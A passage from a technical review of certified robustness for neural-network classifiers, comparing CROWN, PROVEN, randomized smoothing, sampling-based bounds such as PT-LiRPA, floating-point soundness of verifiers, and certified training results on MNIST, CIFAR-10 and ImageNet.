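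*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reduces the number of network runs by passing the noise through a linear approximation of the network around the input and computing the distribution of class probabilities analytically. The paper reports certification almost ten times as fast as standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy. Cohen and colleagues' theorem requires a lower bound on p for the actual base classifier, so the guarantee depends on how well the method accounts for the error of the linear approximation.

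### PROVEN: random noise and CROWN's linear bound

Another approach is to keep the original network and bound the probability that random noise changes its class. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) does this without sampling. It uses CROWN to find a linear function A·x + d that never exceeds the margin in the ball. If this function is positive for at least 99.99% of the noise, so is the margin.

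Let μ be the value of the linear function at x₀, and suppose the noise on each coordinate is independent, symmetric around zero and at most ε in size. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent terms strays from its mean, then gives

P(margin > 0) ≥ 1 − exp(−μ²/(2ε²‖A‖₂²)).

For a probability of 99.99%, μ must be at least 4.29 ε‖A‖₂. CROWN's worst-case guarantee requires μ to be above ε‖A‖₁, which equals 28 ε‖A‖₂ if all 784 coefficients of an MNIST network have equal size. Random noise is much less harmful because its effects on different pixels mostly cancel, whereas an attacker chooses the sign of every change.

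The gains are much smaller than this comparison suggests. The table gives average max-norm radii over ten images per network, with CROWN's adaptive slopes.

| Network | CROWN, worst case | PROVEN, 99.99% | PROVEN, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 2×[20] | 0.02746 | 0.04912 | 0.05307 |
| MNIST 2×[1024] | 0.03158 | 0.05560 | 0.05818 |
| MNIST 4×[1024] | 0.00962 | 0.01288 | 0.01295 |
| CIFAR-10 5×[2048] | 0.00228 | 0.00264 | 0.00265 |
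| CIFAR-10 7×[1024] | 0.00189 | 0.00209 | 0.00210 |

On the deep networks, even allowing a 5% error probability barely increases the bound. The linear function has to be valid throughout the larger ball, so the neuron ranges widen and the relaxation loosens until the function is negative at x₀ itself, and then no assumption about the noise helps.

The set-up is also a problem because, as the paper describes it, the noise stays within CROWN's worst-case radius, where CROWN already proves that no perturbation changes the class. The larger radii are meaningful only if the noise actually extended that far.

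The version for Gaussian noise is approximate, because such noise can leave the ball. Weng and colleagues limit its standard deviation by a three-sigma rule, which is meant to keep 99.7% of the noise inside the ball. That figure is right for a single pixel, but if 784 pixels have independent noise with standard deviation ε/3, all of them stay within ε only about 12% of the time.

### Estimating very small probabilities

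Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate the probability that a random input violates a property. They argue that most applications tolerate some risk, and that a probability says more about a network with known counterexamples than a verdict of "not robust" does. Since violations are rare, they use multilevel splitting, which breaks a small probability into a product of larger ones:

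1. Draw 10,000 points from the ball and keep the tenth with the lowest margins.
2. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 points again.
3. Move each point by 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that would raise its margin above the level the survivors had reached.
4. Repeat until the level reaches zero.

Each full round multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1. Estimating a probability of 10⁻¹² therefore takes about twelve rounds and 120 million network runs, while plain sampling would need about a trillion runs to find a single violation.

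Webb and colleagues tested the method on 500 properties of a small collision-detection network, 172 of which have violations. Splitting found violations of all 172, usually in about three seconds each. Plain sampling with ten billion points took about three minutes and missed the violations of eight properties.

Any violation found this way is a real counterexample. When the method finds none, it stops at a preset threshold (e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, in one experiment) and returns zero. This does not prove that the probability is below the threshold, because the surviving samples may all gather in a part of the ball where the margin is low but positive and miss adversarial inputs in a narrow region elsewhere. Cohen and colleagues declined to use the technique because it seemed to lack formal high-probability guarantees.

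Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, combine a sound analysis with sampling. They first use the analysis to find regions that must contain every violation, then estimate the probability of a violation by sampling more heavily from those regions.

Even an exact probability would not rule out an attack. In the example with 3,072 inputs, about one in 50 billion points in the ball of radius 5 changes the class, although the nearest adversarial input is only 0.594 away. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that against an effective adversary, the distance to the closest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are. They add that counterexamples may even have probability zero.

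### PT-LiRPA: sampled neuron ranges

Marzari and colleagues' method, PT-LiRPA, uses sampling inside CROWN. It draws random inputs from the ball, records the lowest and highest value that each hidden neuron receives, and uses these as the neuron's range. The rest of the calculation follows CROWN. Sampled ranges are never wider than the true ones, so the lines fit more tightly. On the example network at radius 2, 10,000 samples raise the lower bound from −42 to −34.4, close to the true minimum of −33.

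The first guarantee uses the formula from the start of this section. With n samples, Marzari and colleagues state that a neuron's sampled range covers at least a share R of the ball with probability 1 − Rⁿ, which gives 4,603 samples for 99% confidence and 99.9% coverage. But 1 − Rⁿ is the probability for a limit on one side, such as the highest value alone. A range can miss values at both ends, and the correct probability is

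1 − nRⁿ⁻¹ + (n − 1)Rⁿ.

With 4,603 samples the confidence is 94.4%, so the probability of error is 5.6%, more than five times the stated 1%. Reaching 99% confidence takes about 6,636 samples.

The ranges must hold for all neurons in a network at once, which takes many more samples. By the paper's extended formula, each of the four hidden neurons in the example network needs about 24,000 samples for these targets, rather than 10,000. A network with 1,024 hidden neurons needs about 11.8 million per neuron, while the main experiments used 350,000.

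### Coverage of the ball and its worst point

The first guarantee, given enough samples, is that the linear bound holds on at least 99.9% of the ball. If the bound's minimum is positive, the network's predicted class stays the same on that share. A tester can get the same guarantee without CROWN by checking that the network assigns the original class to each of 4,603 random points. Either way, the other 0.1% may contain an adversarial input.

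In the example network, sampling the neuron ranges leads the method to certify too large a radius. With exact ranges and the adaptive slopes, CROWN's bound near the exact distance equals the true minimum. A sampled range for b₁ never quite reaches the corner of the square where b₁ is highest, so the chord is too low there and the bound on f is too high. With 4,603 samples, the range typically stops about 0.09 short, and the method certifies a radius of about 0.345, while the true distance is 0.3415. The coverage claim is still correct, since only about one point in 16,000 at the certified radius changes the class.

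This network has only two inputs, and the error can be much larger than 1% with more. For a first-layer neuron with 784 weights of +1 or −1, CROWN's exact formula gives a range of 784ε on either side of the center. When inputs are sampled at random, the pixel changes mostly cancel and the standard deviation is only about 16ε. The highest of 350,000 samples is then typically near 75ε, so the sampled range is about a tenth of the true one. CROWN's first-layer ranges are already exact, so sampling can tighten them only by leaving out values that real inputs produce.

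### The extreme-value theorems

Marzari and colleagues recognise that coverage is a weaker guarantee and add two theorems about how far a sampled minimum can be from the true one. Theorem 3.5 assumes that the neuron's input has a known Lipschitz constant L. With enough samples, one is likely to fall near the true minimiser, and its value exceeds the minimum by at most L times its distance from that point. But in high dimension, hardly any sample falls near a given point. For 784 inputs and 350,000 samples, the formula gives a 99% probability only that the error is at most about 6.7L. In a max-norm ball of radius 0.03, no two points are more than 1.7 apart in Euclidean distance, so the Lipschitz constant alone already limits the error to 1.7L.

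The formula also does not account for the volume of the sampled ball or for how little of the ball surrounds a minimum in a corner. Marzari and colleagues themselves note that the bound can be too loose to be useful.

Theorem 3.7 widens each range by a correction estimated from the sample. If Y₁ and Y₂ are the two lowest sampled values, the lower end moves down by

(Y₂ − Y₁)/((1 − p)^(−a) − 1),

where a describes how the values thin out towards the minimum and p is the permitted chance of error. The same correction applies to the upper end. For a network with m neurons, Marzari and colleagues state that all ranges are valid with probability at least 1 − 2mp.

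Like CLEVER, this method relies on extreme value theory. It requires the lowest values to follow a limiting distribution of the form 1 − exp(−x^a), which the paper justifies for differentiable networks. For ReLU networks, it proposes treating the on and off states of every ReLU separately, which can produce exponentially many cases. The condition is less of a problem than it was for CLEVER, because a neuron's input varies continuously while the gradient of a ReLU network jumps. But the distribution holds only in the limit of many samples, whereas the binomial bound in randomized smoothing is valid for any number of samples. The exponent a is also an estimate.

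The exponent also seems to be inverted. Under the limiting distribution, the ratio of Y₁'s distance from the true minimum to Y₂'s, raised to the power a, is uniform between 0 and 1. The correction therefore needs the exponent −1/a to suffice with probability 1 − p. With −a, it suffices with probability (1 − p)^(a²). For p = 0.01, that probability is 96% if a = 2, as for b₁ on the example network, and 37% if a = 10.

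For the neuron with 784 weights, the correct a is 784, because the part of the ball where the neuron's value is within a small distance s of its extreme has a volume proportional to s⁷⁸⁴. The samples are so far from the corner where the extreme occurs that the paper's estimate of a is typically about 3. With p = 0.01, the correction then adds roughly 100ε to each end of the range, which still covers only about a quarter of the true range.

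A smaller p makes the range too wide instead. For 99% confidence across 1,024 neurons, p has to be about 0.000005, which would make the correction at least 2,048 times as large as at p = 0.01 and the range hundreds of times wider than the exact one. On an MNIST network of this width, Marzari and colleagues measured an average correction of 8.8% of the lowest sampled value with p = 0.01. In a later comparison with other methods, they state that 1 − 2mp is at least 0.99, but the large certified radii they report are hard to reconcile with corrections thousands of times the measured size.

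For the paper's example network, sampling the output directly at radius 2 gives a corrected range that ends at 18.83, slightly below the true maximum of 18.86. Marzari and colleagues take this as a reason to combine sampling with CROWN, whose relaxation adds slack. The slack often helps. On an MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer, the combined bounds enclosed the exact range of all ten outputs for the image the researchers tested. But the slack is not guaranteed to exceed the sampling error.

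### The reported gains

PT-LiRPA's reported certified radii are up to 3.31 times those of PROVEN and up to 2.26 times those of randomized smoothing, but these figures compare different kinds of guarantees.

| Method | What it samples | What it guarantees | Classifier | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | Gaussian noise around the input | no change of class within the radius | smoothed | at most α, for any sample size |
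| PROVEN | nothing | a minimum share of random noise keeps the class | original | none, if the noise fits the assumptions |
| Multilevel splitting | points steered towards low margins | an estimated share of violations | original | no proven limit |
| PT-LiRPA, coverage | uniform points in the ball | the bound holds on a minimum share of the ball | original | 1 − ψ, with the two-sided formula |
| PT-LiRPA, extreme values | uniform points in the ball | the bound holds on the whole ball | original | 2mp as stated, but only in the limit and with the exponent corrected |

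The next table gives the average radii for ten images per network.

| Network | CROWN | PROVEN | Smoothing | PT-LiRPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 2×[1024], ReLU | 0.0357 | 0.0556 | 0.0461 | 0.0558 |
| MNIST 3×[1024], ReLU | 0.0311 | 0.0352 | 0.0345 | 0.0665 |
| MNIST 4×[1024], sigmoid | 0.0198 | 0.0217 | 0.0244 | 0.0551 |
| CIFAR-10 5×[2048], ReLU | 0.0024 | 0.0026 | 0.0078 | 0.0087 |
| CIFAR-10 7×[1024], ReLU | 0.0020 | 0.0021 | 0.0063 | 0.0047 |

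The factor of 3.31 comes from the five-layer CIFAR-10 network and the factor of 2.26 from the sigmoid network. On the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, smoothing certified the larger radius. Marzari and colleagues copied PROVEN's figures from its paper because they could not run its code, so the images probably differ. CROWN's average on the first network is 0.0316 in the PROVEN paper and 0.0357 here.

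A larger radius is an improvement only if it is still below the true distance, and these results don't include the true distances. Ranges that are too narrow also produce larger radii, as they did on the example network.

The same question arises for the competition benchmarks on which Marzari and colleagues added sampled ranges to α,β-CROWN. On 24 TinyImageNet questions, the number of inputs declared robust rose from 15 to 21, and the total time fell from 1,430 to 426 seconds. On 72 questions about a CIFAR-10 network under smooth changes in brightness, the number declared robust rose from 69 to 71. Standard α,β-CROWN had left all eight of the additional cases undecided, so the evidence that they are robust is the sampled ranges and the failure of attacks to find a counterexample.

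## How floating-point arithmetic affects the guarantee

CROWN's proof assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers. Computers store only a limited number of digits and round the result of almost every operation. In float32, a common format for neural networks, a number has 24 significant binary digits, so one operation can introduce a relative error of up to 2⁻²⁴, or about one part in 17 million.

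A certificate for a deployed network therefore needs three things to be true:

- **The theorem is sound.** In exact arithmetic, CROWN's linear function never exceeds the margin anywhere in the ball.
- **The verifier's calculation is sound.** The bound that the program reports, after its own rounding, is no larger than the exact minimum of that function.
- **The result holds for the deployed network.** The network keeps its class throughout the ball when it runs with rounding on the user's machine.

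The induction over the layers proves the theorem but doesn't account for rounding errors when the computation runs in floating point. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) explains that methods for verifying floating-point calculations directly are extremely inefficient, so researchers mostly verified the real-number version of a network and neglected rounding. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT among the tools that still assume real arithmetic for both the network and the verifier.

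### Rounding in a sum and in a bound

Float32 can represent 16,777,216 and 16,777,218 but not the whole number between them. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, so the order of additions matters:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0, but (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1.

A neuron may add thousands of terms in an order that depends on the software and processor, so two machines can compute different outputs from the same weights and input.

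Rounding errors also affect a verifier's own arithmetic. For the example network with two inputs, the lowest margin is 14 − 41ε when the radius ε is near the true distance, 14/41. The float32 number closest to 14/41 is about two billionths too large. At that radius the exact lowest margin is −0.00000009, so the network is not robust, but float32 rounds 41ε to 14 and gives a bound of 0. A verifier that accepts any bound not below zero would wrongly certify the network at that radius. Murray cites a 2024 study in which rounding inflated certified radii, and Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein found adversarial examples within those inflated radii.

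### The first attacks on verified networks

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched for inputs to a pretrained network that disproved the robustness claims of a complete verifier. These inputs lie almost exactly at distance ε from the point where the class changes, so a small rounding error is enough to make the verifier's answer wrong. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results.

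Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, showed that the problem also affects inputs that are not borderline. They built networks with a backdoor, which changes the network's behaviour on certain trigger inputs, and a complete verifier still declared the networks robust. The verifier's guarantee depends on unlimited precision, but both the network and the verifier used limited precision.

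### Theoretical and practical soundness

In June 2025, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity extended this work in *No Soundness in the Real World*. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's output in exact arithmetic, despite rounding in the verifier's own computation. It is practically sound if its bounds contain the output that the deployed network produces. They tested several well-known verifiers and found none practically sound.

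Their test networks also contained backdoors, but Murray points out that the execution environment triggered them, rather than an input. The order of additions and the numerical precision determined how a network behaved, so it could pass verification and ordinary testing on one machine and then misbehave on another.

The sum above shows why theoretical soundness is not enough. A verifier that subtracts first gets exactly 1, the correct real-number value, without rounding at any step. A deployed network that adds the 1 first gets 0, which is outside the verifier's bounds.

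Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is much harder to compute. One difficulty is the number of possible calculations: there are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers two at a time, and parallel hardware may not use the same one on every run. A verifier can model one machine's exact order and precision, but the certificate then applies only to that machine. Alternatively, it can use an error bound that holds for every order. For a weighted sum of n terms, leaving aside a tiny allowance for numbers very close to zero, this bound is

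|computed − exact| ≤ ((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) Σ|wᵢzᵢ|,

where u is 2⁻²⁴ for float32. For the sum above it allows an error of about 6, although no order gives an error larger than 1. A verifier that adds such an allowance at every neuron gets a looser bound on the margin.

### Outward rounding

The usual fix for rounding errors in the verifier's own calculation is to round every result in the safe direction. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes a tool that encloses each exact result between a floating-point number below it and one above it. On the example network, rounding 41ε up instead of to the nearest number gives a bound of −0.00000095, so the verifier no longer issues the false certificate. PyRAT's sound mode runs only on CPUs, and users can switch it off for speed. The mode guarantees soundness for real arithmetic, but that guarantee does not by itself cover rounding in the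 deployed network.

GPUPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly, is designed to account for both. According to *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020), it replaces each coefficient of its linear bounds with an interval, rounds the two ends outward, and widens every sum to allow for different orders of addition. This doubles the memory it needs and more than doubles the number of operations. GPUPoly also can't use the standard matrix multiplication libraries, because they don't offer this kind of rounding. Since DeepPoly is essentially the same method as CROWN, a similar change would probably increase CROWN's memory use and computation by about as much.

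### Mixed-integer and software verification

Exact methods can also account for the network's rounding. In 2024, Yang and colleagues introduced FMIPVerify, which encloses rounded values in intervals of real numbers and passes the resulting constraints to a mixed-integer solver. They tested it on MNIST and Fashion MNIST images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, using networks about a tenth the size of those Murray tested.

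Another approach is to translate the network into C code and check the code with a general program verifier. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark for such tools. The largest network in the benchmark has 170,000 parameters, and Murray notes that the verifiers solve few of the benchmark's problems.

### Lipschitz certificates for rounded networks

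Murray uses the same margin-over-Lipschitz theorem as CLEVER, but with a proved upper bound on the network's global Lipschitz constant instead of a sampled local estimate. An earlier certifier by Tobler, Syeda and Murray does this check in exact rational arithmetic, and its code is formally verified. Both the theorem and the calculation are therefore sound. Murray asks whether rounding in the network could still invalidate a certificate, or whether the theorem's bound is conservative enough to hold despite the rounding.

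The slack was not always enough. Murray collected 30 counterexamples for each of three float32 networks, at radii from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. In float16, which has 11 significant binary digits, the radii reached 0.009. At the usual 2-norm radii of 0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10, Murray found no counterexample among the certified test images.

But when Murray altered the weights to amplify the rounding errors about a million times, while leaving the real-number calculation almost unchanged, the search refuted 24 certificates on MNIST (0.25% of those issued), 204 on Fashion MNIST (2.5%) and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9%). The altered networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, so an accuracy test would hardly have revealed the problem.

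A larger Lipschitz constant cannot fix this. Rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the rounded network has no finite Lipschitz constant. Murray's repair keeps the constant L of the real-number network and subtracts separate allowances for rounding. It certifies radius ε if, for every rival class,

ĝ(x₀) − Lε − E₀ − E_ε > 0.

Here ĝ(x₀) is the margin computed from the network's rounded outputs at the original input x₀, E₀ bounds the rounding error at x₀, and E_ε bounds it at every input in the ball. The argument uses E₀ to get from the rounded margin at x₀ to the exact one, applies the Lipschitz bound, and then uses E_ε to get back to the rounded margin at the altered input.

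To compute the allowances, Murray bounds the rounding error D_ℓ after each layer ℓ by

D_ℓ = α_ℓ D_(ℓ−1) + β_ℓ.

α_ℓ bounds how much the layer can amplify earlier errors, and β_ℓ is the new error the layer adds. The method also checks that no number becomes too large for the format. Before deployment, a tester can run the network in the more precise float64 format and replace some of these worst-case estimates with measurements, without losing the guarantee.

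The theory covers fully connected networks that use round-to-nearest arithmetic, with additions in any order. The activation function must not introduce rounding, which allows ReLU but excludes tanh and sigmoid. The theory also excludes fused operations and special hardware routines. Murray checked the proofs in the proof assistant Rocq, but the Python program that issues the certificates is not verified.

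The table gives the percentage of test images that each method both certified and found correctly classified. The "measured" column includes the float64 measurements.

| Network | Murray, real arithmetic | Murray, float32 | Murray, float32 measured | DeepPoly, real arithmetic | DeepPoly, float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
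| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |

The DeepPoly results come from GPUPoly and cover a max-norm ball that fits inside Murray's 2-norm ball, so they guarantee less. The float32 column also favors DeepPoly, because Murray's adjusted version leaves out part of the rounding. GPUPoly's own float32 mode certified almost nothing on four of the five networks. DeepPoly adds a rounding allowance to each product in its analysis, and these allowances compound through the network's width and depth.

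Murray's method lost the most on CIFAR-10 because the allowance for rounding grows with the size of the input. CIFAR-10 inputs are about 207 times as large as the certified radius, compared with 35 times for the 62-class EMNIST network, where the method lost less than one point. The two networks have the same hidden layers, so network size doesn't explain the difference. Neither method lost any certificates in float64, and neither certified anything in float16.

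The new method rejected every false certificate from the earlier searches. It took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop processor, while the adjusted GPUPoly took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a graphics card. For the CIFAR-10 network, the Lipschitz bound also had to be computed once, which took 19.5 seconds, compared with tens of hours in exact arithmetic.

### Networks with hidden counterexamples

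Ordinary programming mistakes can also make a verifier wrong, and they are hard to detect when no attack finds a counterexample. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore train networks to have counterexamples in known places. They train each network to misclassify a chosen input near the edge of each ball by a small margin, and use adversarial training to make it robust elsewhere so that attacks do not find the chosen input. The benchmark keeps only the 206 counterexamples, in 26 small networks, that escaped strong attacks, including PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps.

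Three verifiers declared some of these inputs robust. On two networks with average pooling, which replaces each patch of values with its mean, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT wrongly accepted all ten inputs when they split on neurons. Both compute bounds with the same library, which treated the step from one patch to the next as always equal to the patch width. The library's developers have since corrected the mistake. The 2023 version of Marabou failed on a tanh network and two vision transformers. Marabou's developers suspect the connection to an external solver, but the exact cause is unknown.

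The α,β-CROWN team later brought the benchmark to VNN-COMP. Kaulen and colleagues report that every question in the 2025 version had a counterexample, so a claim of robustness probably indicated a bug. The original benchmark also includes inputs without planted counterexamples, so developers cannot assume the answer. Another competition benchmark, SAT ReLU, encodes 100 random logical formulas as networks, and half of the formulas have a solution. The correct answer is known for every question, including those where the property holds.

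Rounding also complicates checking a counterexample. In 2026, the competition's organisers ran every submitted input through the same version of the reference software. If the output violated the property only when they allowed an error of 0.0001, the tool received its points, but the counterexample could not refute another tool's claim of robustness. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference output is itself rounded, so borderline cases can still depend on the software. In the longer term, they aim to require tools to supply proofs of robustness.

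### What rounding adds to CLEVER's error

CLEVER also computes margins and gradients in floating point, and, as Goodfellow noted, small gradients can round to zero. Its theorem also requires a finite Lipschitz constant, which the rounded network does not have. So even with the exact constant L of the real-number network, the bound would need allowances for rounding error like Murray's.

Murray's certificate can use a local constant as long as it is valid throughout the ball. CLEVER's estimate is not guaranteed to be, because the sample may have missed the steepest slope. Adding the allowances would correct for rounding but not for sampling error, which appears to be much larger on ordinary networks. In Jordan and Dimakis's tests on small MNIST networks, CLEVER's max-norm estimate of L was 37% too low on average. By contrast, Murray's searches refuted the earlier certifier's certificates for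 ordinary float32 networks only at radii of about two millionths or less.

CROWN's bounds are often loose enough to absorb small rounding errors, but this is not guaranteed. Branch and bound tightens the bounds, so rounding is more likely to invalidate a certificate from α,β-CROWN when the certified radius is very close to the true distance. The risk is greatest with a network from an untrusted source, because its weights may have been chosen to make rounding errors large. For such a network, a certificate that assumes real arithmetic is not enough. A user can instead specify the number format and use a verifier that accounts for rounding in both the network's calculation and its own, although it will certify fewer inputs.

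## Which method suits which network and purpose

CLEVER needs only the class scores and their gradients at sampled inputs, so it runs on any differentiable classifier. CROWN needs the full computation graph (every operation between input and output) and linear bounds for each nonlinear operation.

*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes an open-source Python library from IBM that includes the targeted and untargeted CLEVER scores. Its CLEVER functions need a classifier that returns class gradients, as TensorFlow and PyTorch networks do. For tree ensembles, which have no useful gradients, the library has a separate verification method. The paper says that CLEVER "estimates" a lower bound, but also that a change smaller than this number leaves the class the same, which is true of a proved bound but not of the CLEVER score.

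CROWN also needs far more memory than CLEVER. To find the ranges of a layer's neurons, it uses a table of coefficients with one row for each of those neurons and one column for each neuron in the earlier layer that the backward pass has reached. Between two convolutional layers with 64 channels of 32 × 32 neurons each, the full table has 4.3 billion entries and takes 17 gigabytes in float32, compared with the 24 gigabytes on the graphics card that α,β-CROWN used at VNN-COMP 2026. A program can save memory by processing the rows in batches or skipping stable neurons. Optimising the slopes takes more memory, and the number of slopes grows with the square of the depth.

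### How large a network can be

The largest networks with useful certificates have architectures designed for certification. *LipNeXt* builds classifiers with up to two billion parameters in which no layer can increase the 2-norm distance between two inputs. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is usually a very loose bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, but in these classifiers it is tight enough to use in the margin-over-Lipschitz theorem. A certificate therefore takes a single run of the network. The weight matrices are orthogonal, so they preserve the length of every vector. The network combines information from neighbouring pixels by shifting some channels by one position instead of using ordinary convolutions. The paper proves that a convolution on a single channel preserves distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

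On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter version classifies 57.0% of images correctly and certifies 41.2% at a 2-norm radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. A version trained for radius 1 classifies 41.0% correctly and certifies 22.4%. Randomized smoothing had already certified 37% at radius 1 in 2019, but its certificates have a small chance of being wrong and require running the network many times per image.

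CROWN and its extensions work on more ordinary architectures. The number of inputs that can vary matters as much as the number of parameters. Ladner and colleagues list an image-generating network with up to 68 million parameters among the 2026 benchmarks, but only five of its inputs vary. The residual networks for CIFAR-100, where all 3,072 inputs vary, have at most 3.8 million parameters.

Transformers are much harder to verify. The α,β-CROWN team deliberately kept the two in the competition small, with two or three layers, three attention heads and fewer than 80,000 parameters, whereas practical vision transformers have millions. The team also replaced layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, with batch normalisation. The two networks classify only 60% and 62% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and α,β-CROWN still could not prove robustness in 77 of the 200 test cases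 at a max-norm radius of 1/255.

For the 2-norm, the recent SDP-CROWN improves considerably on CROWN by adding constraints from semidefinite programming to its linear bounds. On networks trained to have small Lipschitz constants, Chiu and colleagues raised verified accuracy by a further 2% to 11.5% with a similar amount of computation. Their method, combined with branch and bound, certified more than three times as many images as β-CROWN on two other CIFAR-10 networks.

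### Training a network for certification

A network can resist strong attacks and still be very hard to certify. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on attacked images. At a max-norm radius of 2/255, it withstood AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, on 72.4% of the test images. But α,β-CROWN could not verify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

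Certified training makes the bound part of the training loss. In the simplest version, interval arithmetic computes a lower bound mⱼ on the margin over each rival class j, and training minimises

log(1 + Σ exp(−mⱼ)).

This loss is small only if every bound is well above zero. Training can achieve this by increasing the margins or by narrowing the neurons' intervals. A neuron is unstable only if its interval extends to both sides of zero, so narrower intervals leave fewer unstable neurons. CROWN then has fewer neurons to relax, and branch and bound has fewer to split.

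The restriction on the weights reduces accuracy on unaltered images. In the results that Melis and colleagues collected, pure interval training at 2/255 gives 67.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.7% for their adversarially trained network.

CROWN-IBP (2019), the variant of CROWN that keeps interval ranges for the hidden neurons, was an early attempt to train with a tighter bound. With ten classes, its single backward pass needs nine rows of coefficients rather than one row per hidden neuron, so it is fast enough to repeat at every training step. The radius starts near zero and grows during training, while the loss gradually shifts from the CROWN bound to the interval bound. The CROWN bound helps most early on, when the interval bounds are very loose. Researchers still use CROWN-IBP. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) includes a ResNet-18 trained with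 it at 8/255 among its certified defences.

One might expect tighter bounds to produce better networks, but in training the loosest ones usually work best. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* attributes this to the interval bound being smoother and more continuous, which makes it easier to optimise. The best current methods mix it with adversarial training. MTL-IBP, for example, minimises

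(1 − α) × loss on attacked images + α × interval loss.

This α is unrelated to CROWN's slopes. A verifier checks the finished network, so the certificates are sound even though the mixture doesn't bound the worst-case loss.

Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, changes the first term so that the network learns to give attacked images the same class probabilities that an adversarially trained "teacher" gives the unaltered ones. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, reducing α from 0.05 increased ordinary accuracy, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* introduces CC-Dist, which trains the network to match the teacher's internal features instead of its class probabilities.

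Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust. The table lists some of the best recent results.

| Data set | Norm and radius | Method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | max norm, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | max norm, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | max norm, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8% | 40.4% |
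| CIFAR-10 | max norm, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet | max norm, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, wide network | 41.9% | 28.4% |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | max norm, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.6% | 14.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2-norm, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet | 2-norm, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% |

The MTL-IBP results come from Ladner and colleagues, and the SortNet result comes from Melis and colleagues' comparison. SortNet uses a special architecture with a Lipschitz constant of 1 instead of ReLUs. The CIFAR-10 version of LipNeXt has 512 million parameters and was also trained on artificially generated images.

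Networks without certificates still do much better against attacks. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reports that the best one for CIFAR-10, trained on 300 million generated images, withstands attacks on 74% of images, while the best certified accuracy in the table at the usual attack radius of 8/255 is 40.4%. More data also helps certified networks. In one study the review cites, doubling the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

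### Claiming that no attack exists within a radius

Only a certified bound can prove that no perturbation within a given radius changes the network's prediction. Neither a failed attack nor a CLEVER score above the radius proves this, though a single adversarial example within the radius is enough to refute it.

Certificates and attacks together give a range for the true robust accuracy over a whole test set. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, Melis and colleagues' AD-CERT network has a certified accuracy of 65.1% and withstands AutoAttack on 68.4% of images, so its true robust accuracy is between those figures. For its adversarially trained teacher, the range is about zero to 72.4%. The teacher may well be more robust, but nobody can prove it with current verifiers.

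If one verifier fails to certify an input, another may still succeed. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki et al., 2026) therefore applies a fast verifier first and a slower one only to the inputs that the first fails to certify. On an MNIST network, semidefinite programming alone certified 22% of the inputs in 156 minutes. Running a linear-programming verifier first raised this to 36% and cut the time to 72 minutes. Attacks showed that at most 48% of the inputs could be certified. The slower verifier should in principle have certified every input that the faster one did, but its solver failed to converge on some of them.

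### Ranking models

The best argument for CLEVER is that a ranking can be correct even if every score is too low, as long as the scores are too low by about the same factor. In the 2018 comparison, CLEVER's average scores stayed roughly proportional to the attack distances at every depth, while the certified bounds loosened as the networks got deeper. Ranking those networks by a certified bound would probably have exaggerated the differences between them.

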